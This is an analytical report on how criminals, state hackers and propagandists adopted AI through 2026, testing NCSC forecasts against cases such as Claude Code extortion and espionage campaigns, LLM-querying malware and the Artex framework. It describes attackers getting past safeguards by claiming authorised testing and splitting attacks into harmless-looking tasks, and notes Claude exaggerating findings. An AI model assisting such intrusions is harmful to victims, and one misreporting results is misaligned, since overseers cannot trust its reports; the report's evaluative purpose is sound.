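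Bot operators use LLMs to make large numbers of social media accounts look more human. The University of Edinburgh's announcement lists this among the most successful uses in the study, and says some of the bots harass women while others make money from fraud. The operators still need to introduce automation slowly and manage the accounts by hand to avoid bans. In 2026 they also talked much more about phone farms, collections of real phones that one operator uses to run many accounts. Phone farms are older than chatbots, but Hughes and colleagues think AI has contributed substantially to their growing popularity.

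Forum members use AI in romance scams and to sell sexual chats under a false identity. It helps them talk to more people at once, create pictures and cloned voices, and pass identity checks when they open fake accounts. AI improved an existing method, since fraudsters were already using recorded videos and prepared conversations. Few appear to have made much money from it. One member guessed that if 5,000 people tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

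Scammers also reported that they were losing victims because of AI. Some thought that lonely people were turning to companion chatbots, and that the remaining targets had become more suspicious of automated messages. A few members concluded that conversations with a real person had become more valuable, and recommended advertising them at a higher price. These are scammers' impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that easy automation can reduce the value of what it produces.

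### Do security companies see what the forums miss?

Rapid7 sees a much larger role for AI than Hughes and colleagues do. It argues that AI "lowers friction, increases speed, and expands the range of actors" who can carry out tasks that used to need more time, skill or help. Its examples include writing phishing messages, researching targets, translating conversations with victims, forging documents, correcting code and sorting through stolen files.

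Part of the disagreement is about which skills count. Most of Rapid7's examples involve language or office work, and the evidence on phishing and fraud supports the claim that AI has made such work easier. Hughes and colleagues write mainly about hacking and programming, but they agree that AI has done far more to speed up the production of convincing messages and other routine material than to change hacking.

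Rapid7's evidence on technical skill is weaker. Its article shows advertisements and price lists but gives no figures for how many people bought the tools or what they achieved. Rapid7 argues that KawaiiGPT, a free or very cheap criminal chatbot, draws in beginners by making crime look easy and safe, but acknowledges little evidence that the tool does anything sophisticated. The claim about beginners is plausible, but establishing it would require evidence that KawaiiGPT's users committed crimes they would not otherwise have attempted.

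Sophos is more cautious. Since January 2026, its researchers have seen more forum members trying to hire or partner with AI specialists. This suggests real demand, but also that using AI well still takes skill, since criminals would have less need for specialists if a chatbot could make anyone an expert. Sophos also says, against its own commercial interest, that only a limited number of offenders have made generative AI part of their tools for deceiving people.

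The study by Dupont and colleagues also has a commercial connection, because Paquette works for Flare, which monitors criminal forums for its customers and supplied the data. Flare's AI search tool returned 12,707 threads, from which the researchers selected 163 to analyse. The tool may have missed relevant threads, particularly those full of slang. Flare would benefit from evidence of a serious new threat, yet the study concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025.

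Forum evidence usually misses organised gangs and government hackers, but this weakness may be smaller in this study because the sample includes forums that admit members only by invitation or after careful vetting. Two of these elite forums, XSS and Exploit, supplied about 45 per cent of the conversations, and the researchers rated almost a third of all conversations as technically advanced. Even on the elite forums, members were still debating which tools to use and what to use them for.

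But members of elite forums may keep their most profitable methods to themselves, and some posters are undercover security analysts. The data also end in July 2025, before the widespread adoption that Hughes and colleagues observed in 2026. The forums are therefore poor evidence about what the most capable criminals do with AI, though much better evidence about what beginners do with it.

The prediction that chatbots would lower the skill barrier was partly right. Chatbots made it easier to write convincingly in a foreign language, run many conversations at once and fill a website with text, so people who lacked those skills can now attempt more kinds of fraud. Europol's stronger claim, that people would need no prior knowledge, did not hold for hacking on the forums up to July 2026, where the people who gained most from AI could already program. The forum studies all end before the AI-assisted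 attacks recorded since September 2026, so they can't show whether beginners took part in those attacks.

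## Did AI change malware, ransomware and hacking?

The forum studies mostly miss government hackers and organised gangs. The best evidence about these groups comes from AI companies and from the agencies and security firms that investigate break-ins. Until mid-2025, these sources mostly found hackers using language models much as office workers did. Some attackers then began using AI agents to carry out whole stages of a break-in, and in autumn 2026 British and American officials reported a wave of AI-assisted attacks.

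### Research, translation and debugging in 2023 and 2024

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft published an early detailed account of government hackers using OpenAI's models. They had closed accounts linked to five groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had looked up public information, translated technical papers, corrected code and drafted text for phishing. OpenAI concluded that its models gave them only limited, incremental help. Its outside testers had found the same with GPT-4 a year earlier.

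In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 hacking and propaganda operations that year but had seen no meaningful breakthrough in creating malware. Google's threat analysts reached a similar view in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), finding that government-linked groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, Google's chatbot, and worked faster but gained no new abilities. The two companies observed different users, so their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible, though neither could see groups that ran their own models.

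BlackBerry's January 2023 survey included a correct forecast that a successful cyberattack would be "credited to ChatGPT" within a year. That November, ransomware locked the systems of a company in Hangzhou, China, and the attackers demanded 20,000 units of a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Chinese police arrested four people who, according to the state news agency, admitted to improving the ransomware with ChatGPT's help. The news came out in late December, just inside the year.

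The 51 per cent who expected such an attack were right by the survey's wording. But the suspects also searched for weaknesses, broke in and made the demand, and nobody has shown that they needed a chatbot for any of it. The forecast's success therefore shows very little about how dangerous ChatGPT was.

### Agents inside the network in 2025

The first clear change came with coding agents, which write programs, run them and act on the results. In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services and religious institutions. He threatened to publish the data unless they paid. The agent helped him search for vulnerable systems, collect passwords and get further into the victims' networks. It also analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much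 each victim could afford, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

The same report described a person in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to build its harder parts without Claude. This is one of the few documented cases that fit the 2023 fear that unskilled people would produce working malware.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more ambitious campaign, which it had discovered in September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It told the model that the work was authorised security testing, and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless, much as Europol had predicted in 2023. Anthropic estimated that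 AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. An Anthropic official told the *Wall Street Journal* that as many as four of the intrusions succeeded.

The share of work that AI does can be turned into a rough estimate of uplift. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *a* of the labour in an intrusion, and checking the AI's results takes a fraction *c* of the original labour. The same staff can then run more intrusions by a factor of

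1 / (1 − *a* + *c*)

If AI does 80 to 90 per cent of the work and nobody has to check it, the same number of people can carry out five to ten times as many intrusions. But Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work or secrets that turned out to be public. If AI does 85 per cent of the work and checking takes 15 per cent of the original human effort, the factor falls to about 3.3. Even this may be too high, because the AI's share of the steps in an attack isn't the same as its share of the hours people would have needed.

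Several security researchers objected to Anthropic's account. The company had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let other defenders check whether the same group had attacked them. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which critics took as a sign that AI had added little. Some also pointed out that Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful.

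The missing traces are the most serious problem, because without them outsiders cannot verify who the attackers were or what happened to the victims. The use of ordinary tools is a weaker objection, because the claimed benefit was saved labour, and an agent that runs common tools without supervision still provides that. Anthropic also had some reason to keep quiet about a campaign in which its product broke into companies and invented some of its findings.

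### Malware that consults a language model

People can use a chatbot to help write malware, but malware can also contact a language model while it is running. Google reported examples of this in November 2025. Promptflux prompted Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but it was still experimental and could not yet break into any system. Russian military hackers used Promptsteal against Ukraine. It prompted an open-weight model hosted online to generate commands for collecting information from the victim's computer, rather than carrying all its instructions in its own code.

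This technique could make malware harder to recognise, because defenders often look for code they have seen before. But the malware has to reach a model over the internet, which gives defenders a new way to stop it. The company that hosts the model can close the account.

By May 2026 Google had found more such programs. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Promptspy, malware for Android phones that sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and servers behind it and found no infected apps in its official store. Hackers linked to Russia used two other programs against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code as camouflage, and one included 32 separate checks for whether the computer was on daylight saving time. Google did not measure how often this camouflage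 worked, so the programs are evidence that hackers had adopted AI for this purpose, but not that it helped them.

### An AI-built exploit in May 2026

Google's May report also described the first zero-day exploit that its analysts believed a hacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw the maker has not yet fixed. It let an intruder who already had a valid password get past the second login check of a popular administration tool. Established criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google helped the tool's makers fix the flaw. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors had probably interfered with the exploit.

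Google based its judgement largely on how the code looked. The code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an official-looking severity score that a model had apparently made up. This is strong evidence that AI wrote the program, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code. Google had high confidence that AI helped with both. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the targeted software's logic, which language models can detect more easily than older scanning tools.

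In the same report, Google wrote of "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, and some of its examples fit that description. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. A group with suspected links to China used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a Japanese technology firm. But Google also found that attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do.

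Google's later reports emphasized automation more. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covered the September edition. In November, Google announced its findings in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a post that also promoted its own AI security product. Government reports from the same weeks are a useful check because the agencies that wrote them were not selling anything.

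### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, three NCSC officials wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to hacking tools, keep track of what it has tried and let it choose the next step. Developers had built these frameworks so that companies could test their own defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

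The best known of these frameworks is Artex, which was free for anyone to download when it came out in July 2026. Criminals and other hackers were using it by August, according to an FBI alert quoted by Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Artex was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and that the NCSC named five similar frameworks.

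The code-sharing site GitHub stopped offering Artex on 8 October, but this did little to contain it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a search of internet records up to 24 November that found 8,427 Artex control panels. About 90 per cent first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the number is not a count of attackers.

On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from Artex to the whole class of tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against government, police and other important organisations around the world, covering every stage from researching a target to stealing its data. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI.) Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*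 (2026) reports that the AI agents combined several small configuration mistakes to gain an administrator's powers. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks.

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the commission's figures for leaks caused by unauthorised access.

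| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The table's April to August figure is the 2,094 reports since April minus those from September and October. Reports had already roughly doubled before September, and they were then about five times as frequent in October as in September.

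Part of the October jump may come from a few large attacks. Many firms use the same cloud services, so one break-in at a provider can produce reports from all its customers. The figures also show when companies reported a leak, not when it happened, and they exclude financial and telecoms firms. The commission's data do not show which attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* states that many of the leaks "are thought" to involve it, but does not say who thinks so or why. The timing fits the British and American warnings, but the 830 reports are not a count of AI attacks.

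The British evidence seems inconsistent. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC announced the marked rise, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws that AI was uncovering. The NCSC launched its annual review that day, but the review covers the year to 31 August, so some of its conclusions may already have been out of date. The marked rise was also in AI-assisted attacks specifically, which can increase sharply while the total number of attacks changes little if attackers are switching from older methods.

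AI-assisted attacks have also become easier to recognise. A hacker who asked a chatbot for advice in 2024 left no sign of it on the victim's computers. Artex often left its name in the victim's records, and the frameworks try so many things so quickly that they attract attention. Some of the rise may therefore be AI use that investigators would previously have missed. I still expect most of the rise to be real, since the tools were new and several governments noticed the attacks within a few weeks of each other.

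According to the NCSC, the agents exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools they operated gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The agents did change the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. Johnson describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker named a health organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in. With almost no guidance, the agent found and exploited a common kind of website flaw within 90 minutes.

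### Why the forum studies gave little warning

Up to July 2026, forum members were still complaining that AI had not improved their hacking or made them richer. Within about two months, the NCSC was seeing a marked rise in attacks. This may be because different people were responsible for the attacks. The FBI found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using Artex, and CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

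Better models are another possible explanation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". But better models cannot explain much of the autumn's activity, because many attackers were using older, freely available ones. A CrowdStrike analyst noted that these older models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and that an attacker whose request fails can start again.

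The most convincing explanation is that capable models arrived before tools that made them easy to use. Artex appeared in July, the month the longest forum study ended. Hughes and colleagues had found that beginners preferred ready-made scripts to a chatbot they had to instruct and correct. A framework like Artex is much closer to a ready-made script, because it spares users most of the planning and repeated correction that made chatbots frustrating.

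If this is right, the forum studies were accurate about chatbots and coding assistants but could not foresee what would happen once someone packaged them into a tool. This doesn't show that beginners carried out the autumn attacks, because people still choose the targets and supervise the agents, and no government has published evidence of how skilled those people are. Repeating the forum research with posts from August 2026 onwards would be a good test, since novices who succeeded with a free tool should have posted plenty of boasts and requests for help.

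### Ransomware and the claim that 80 per cent of attacks used AI

The NCSC thought it likely that AI would add to the ransomware threat by January 2026. Chainalysis has estimated how much victims paid.

| Year | Ransomware payments |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About $570 million |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million |

Ransom payments more than doubled in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, but that was before the NCSC's forecast. Part of the rise is better explained by a gang called Clop, which used a single flaw in a file-transfer program to steal data from thousands of organisations that year. Payments fell in 2024, after police disrupted LockBit, the largest gang, and more victims refused to pay. The further fall in 2025 may disappear, because Chainalysis raises its estimates as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts. Its first figure for 2024 was $814 million,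 about 9 per cent below the current one, and a similar correction would make 2025 roughly equal to 2024. Comparable totals for 2026 will not be available until the year is over.

Ransomware gangs publish the names of organisations they claim to have attacked, and Chainalysis reported that these claims rose by about 50 per cent in 2025. If payments fell by 8 per cent over the same period, the average income per claimed victim fell to about 61 per cent of its earlier level (0.92/1.5). AI might have helped gangs attack more small organisations, which could pay less. But the gangs mostly name victims who have not paid, so the lists also grow when more victims refuse to pay, and some gangs invent victims or reuse old ones.

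The forecast was only partly correct. The Hangzhou case and the ransomware seller Anthropic found show that AI contributed something. But payments did not rise after January 2024, and no available data separate AI's effect from other influences on the number of victims.

In April 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school and Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based security products, released a working paper claiming that AI was behind 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. They had examined about 2,800 incidents from 2024. The business press and security marketers repeated the figure for months.

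In October 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that the paper counted nearly every large ransomware gang as an AI user without good evidence. It even included Emotet, a criminal network that police had taken down in 2021. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, ridiculed the method. The business school withdrew the paper within days.

Better evidence about the gangs would still not have supported the headline, because the paper's 80 per cent was the share of attacks by groups that used AI, whether or not they used it in those attacks. Suppose ten gangs carry out 100 attacks each, and one member of each of eight gangs once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note. This method would attribute 800 of the 1,000 attacks to AI, though it may have played a part in only eight. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use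 AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It would hardly have presented this as a forecast if four fifths of ransomware attacks had already depended on AI in 2024.

### Testing the NCSC's table

In a January 2024 table, the NCSC predicted how much AI would help three kinds of attacker by January 2026. The next table covers the three activities that concern hacking itself, including lateral movement (spreading inside a network).

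| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states and organised crime | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and exploits | Forecast: realistic possibility of uplift. Partly borne out: Russian hackers used malware that consults a model, with unknown benefit | Forecast: minimal uplift. Roughly borne out by the deadline, but doubtful after the exploit of May 2026 | Forecast: moderate uplift. Partly borne out: one seller built ransomware with Claude, but forum members mostly failed |
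| Lateral movement | Forecast: minimal uplift. Not borne out: an agent did much of this work in the campaign of September 2025 | Forecast: minimal uplift. Probably not borne out, because of the 2025 extortion case | Forecast: no uplift. No clear counterexample by the deadline, but doubtful since August 2026 |
| Data theft | Forecast: uplift. Borne out: Claude sorted stolen data by its value to the attackers | Forecast: uplift. Borne out: Claude used stolen accounts to suggest ransoms | Forecast: uplift. Untestable: no good record of novices |

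These verdicts rest on a handful of cases, nearly all reported by AI companies, and most give clearer evidence of what attackers used AI for than of how much they gained. In the data theft cells, the NCSC expected attackers to use AI to summarise stolen files and find the valuable ones. This prediction did well because language models were already good at that task, and both of Anthropic's 2025 cases included it. The NCSC also expected attackers to train AI models on stolen data, but no published case has shown this.

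The clearest mistake concerned lateral movement, which the NCSC had thought would continue to rely on human expertise "in the near term". This was a fair description of chatbots that could only give advice, but an agent can do the work itself, for example by trying a stolen password and then trying something else if it fails. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) notes that some of the autumn 2026 attacks gave intruders a foothold from which agents or people could continue.

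The NCSC also misjudged what would hold attackers back. It wrote that good training data would remain crucial up to 2025, and thought the most advanced states might train a model on their collections of malware. In the known cases, attackers mostly gave tools to a commercial or open model that someone else had trained. Data still had some value. Google found hackers experimenting with giving a model a collection of 85,000 old software flaws as reference material. But anyone could download that collection, so it gave states no special advantage.

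The NCSC's forecast assumed no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI", but that assumption does not excuse its error about lateral movement. The NCSC gave artificial general intelligence as its example of such a breakthrough. Coding agents were a large improvement, but the Claude of September 2025, which made up passwords, fell far short of artificial general intelligence.

### The NCSC's second forecast

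In May 2025, before Anthropic published either of its cases, the NCSC issued a new forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It uses the same probability terms as its last one, so its predictions are just as easy to compare with events.

| Prediction for the period to 2027 | Stated likelihood | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves attacks on known flaws, so unpatched systems face more of them | Almost certain | Borne out, with a visible rise from September 2026 |
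| AI strengthens existing methods more than it creates new ones | Highly likely | Borne out so far |
| More kinds of attackers get AI-enabled tools for breaking in | Highly likely | Borne out, largely through free frameworks |
| AI helps skilled attackers find and use zero-days | Highly likely | Partly borne out, with a first known case in May 2026 |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | No public case so far |

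This was a better forecast than the first. The agency shifted its focus from phishing to software flaws, where agents proved most useful. It also predicted that criminals would repurpose commercial security-testing programs. It expected skilled criminals to sell the results as a service, but Artex's developers had published it openly and for free.

The prediction about full automation has held so far, but more narrowly than the word "unlikely" suggests. Within four months of its publication, an agent was doing most of the work in an espionage campaign. The prediction still holds because people chose the targets and made the important decisions, and because the attacks of autumn 2026 used known weaknesses and so were not "advanced". The first reason would no longer apply if an attacker let an agent choose its own targets, which would not require a better model.

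Even in 2026, the agency may have been predicting dates that were too late. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive said that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. His staff were describing something close to that in November 2026. The prediction isn't wrong, since "by 2028" includes 2026, but an organisation that planned its repairs around 2028 would have started too late.

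### Which of the early predictions came too soon?

The NCSC had been almost certain that AI would increase the number and impact of cyber attacks by January 2026. Its 2024 annual review said criminals were already using AI to do this, but the agency was judging its own forecast and gave no count of the attacks. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software repairs.

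The NCSC's prediction was surely correct if any increase counts, because AI had been writing phishing emails since 2023. If it meant an increase that defenders would notice, it is best judged too early, because the visible rise began about eight months after the deadline. The NCSC had also expected attackers to get into networks through better phishing, but the autumn attacks mostly targeted neglected internet-connected systems directly.

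In October 2023, the British government correctly judged that AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. Its view that criminals would have less success with novel malware also held for the period it covered. But anyone who assumed that these limits would last much longer would have been wrong.

Early fears about malware have proved the least accurate. BlackBerry's respondents and many commentators in 2023 expected chatbots to lead to many new malicious programs. The AI agents that caused the most trouble in 2026 used ordinary security software to exploit weaknesses that their victims could have fixed, and the NCSC found that standard precautions would have prevented nearly all of that trouble.

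## Did propagandists adopt language models, and did it help them?

Propagandists adopted language models quickly. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues judged that the models would be useful for influence operations, and by May 2024 groups from at least four countries were using ChatGPT in such operations. The researchers' more tentative predictions are harder to assess. An operation can publish far more than before and still have almost no readers, so we need to separate evidence of output from evidence of influence.

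### What operators used the models for

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, after closing accounts behind five of them (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*). Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one from a commercial firm in Israel. They mostly used the models to write and translate comments and articles, and to correct code.

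By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, though this total includes hackers and fraudsters. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. The October edition found that operators were mostly fitting AI into their existing routines, and that some used several companies' models. One Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, came back after a ban. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), it also turned to other companies' tools to make videos.

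OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most detailed case. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. In one, operators spread a false obituary of a living dissident, with photographs of a gravestone. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called the effort "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

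In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider programme ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers but still employed hundreds of people.

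Other operators wanted help with routine office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that asked for code to log in to social media automatically and for help sorting usernames and links into spreadsheets. According to OpenAI, they also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including workers, students and mothers.

Meta and Google reached similar conclusions from different evidence. Meta can see fake accounts and their audiences, but not what operators type into another company's chatbot. In August 2024 it reported that generative AI had given the networks it removed only incremental gains in productivity and content. Google, which can see requests to Gemini, reported in January 2025 that propagandists used it for research, translation, inventing personas and looking for ways to reach more people. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters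 of this use.

### How far did the campaigns spread?

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Nimmo published the scale in 2020 at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | Spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the first community |
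| 2 | Several platforms with no spread beyond the first community, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick up the material |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person amplifies it |
| 6 | It leads to a government response or another concrete action, or carries a risk of violence |

The next table gives OpenAI's ratings for a selection of its cases.

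| Report | Operation | Likely origin | Furthest known spread | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations | Russia, China, Iran, Israel | Little or no real audience | None above 2 |
| October 2024 | Stop News | Russia | Several communities and platforms | 3 |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | China | An X account with 17,000 followers, probably hijacked | Low 2 |
| February 2026 | Fish Food | Russia | A tweet with over 150,000 views | High 3 |
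| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Several countries, including Pakistan | Articles on Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | No Bell | Russia | Articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| June 2026 | Posts about technology and tariffs, and about data centres | China | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
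| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Comments by a member of the European Parliament | 5 |

A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but it reached Category 4 because some regional news sites published its articles. Fish Food worked with Rybar, a Russian propaganda brand with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, but stayed in Category 3 because no mainstream outlet picked up its material. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone believed what they read.

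The highest ratings all date from 2026, but the only Category 5 case is poor evidence that AI was making propaganda more successful. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

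The deception depended on a fake email address and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to generate some forged material, but a competent forger could have produced an official-looking letter to a school without AI. In some of the reports, the operators took credit for events they had not caused.

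The Iranian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published the same day, is better evidence that language models helped propagandists. Its operators invented seven writers, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, and placed almost 100 of them in small outlets around the world. The London-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21. Some placements were less impressive, such as those in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post without review. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write such convincing articles a few years earlier.

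### A Russian site before and after AI

Takedown reports rarely show what a propagandist achieved before using AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) were able to compare DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly was a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, and its journalists were all fictional. It helped to spread invented stories about Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

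DC Weekly published these inventions among a steady supply of ordinary news to make the site look genuine. Until September 2023 it copied this news almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, a Russian state outlet. On 20 September it began using a language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the wording no longer matched anything else online, and because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One note identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-3. Others showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards NATO and a bias towards Republicans.

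The researchers downloaded DC Weekly's articles before the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 published from April to November. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. The researchers left the two months just before the switch out of their baseline, because output had fallen then and including them would have exaggerated the gain.

AI increased the site's output even though copying an article is easier than rewriting it, probably because the site had been running short of suitable articles to copy. Only a few partisan outlets published news with the right slant, whereas a model could add that slant to almost any article and translate Russian ones. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, which probably helped them choose what to publish.

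The researchers also concluded that the site covered a wider range of subjects. Software estimated what share *pᵢ* of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and they then calculated the article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

An article about one topic scores zero, and an article split evenly between two scores 0.69. The average rose 55 per cent, from 0.29 to 0.45. But this average measures how many topics a typical article mixes, so a site with a thousand single-topic articles would score zero even if it covered all 28 topics. The change in sources is better evidence of broader coverage. In a separate test, the researchers found much more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after allowing for news from Ukraine and Israel.

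To test persuasiveness, they chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and analyzed the responses of 880 participants. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

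Matching the older articles was a respectable result, because people at established partisan outlets had written many of them. But the survey showed the articles to people who might never have visited the site, and the researchers had no figures for its real audience. They also had no similar site without AI for comparison, and they acknowledge that the site's operators may have changed other things in September 2023. The experiment tested the rewritten news, which was mainly background. The carefully invented stories, such as the one about the yachts, spread much further.

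### Why more text seldom brought more readers

Goldstein and colleagues had recognised that propagandists need distribution as well as text, and the Fish Food case is almost a natural experiment on this. One prompt produced seven tweets, and six X accounts each posted one of them. The most successful tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views, while the least successful came from an account with 827 followers and got 57 views.

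AI wrote all six tweets, so its use can't explain the difference. The number of followers explains much of it but not all, since the larger account got about one view for every four followers and the smaller one about one for every 15.

A network of unpopular accounts can't easily make up for this by posting more. The instructions for the Rudnev campaign required each fake account to post 20 times a day. If 100 accounts did so and each post got five views, the network would get 10,000 views a day and need 15 days to match the one successful tweet. If AI doubled the network's output, it would still need more than a week.

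Real campaigns have done worse than this. CyberScoop reported that an early Russian campaign with apparently AI-written articles got at most a handful of views per post, despite its many accounts. In the campaign against Takaichi, the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The operators themselves reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. Although a model can write posts for a new account in seconds, the account still lacks years of history and loyal followers.

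Russia's best-known operation before chatbots reached a much larger audience with a modest amount of text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes how a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. They used 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. By comparison, DC Weekly alone averaged about 650 articles a week in 2023. Platforms were much less watchful in 2016, so the comparison isn't exact, but a shortage of text didn't stop the earlier operation from reaching a large audience.

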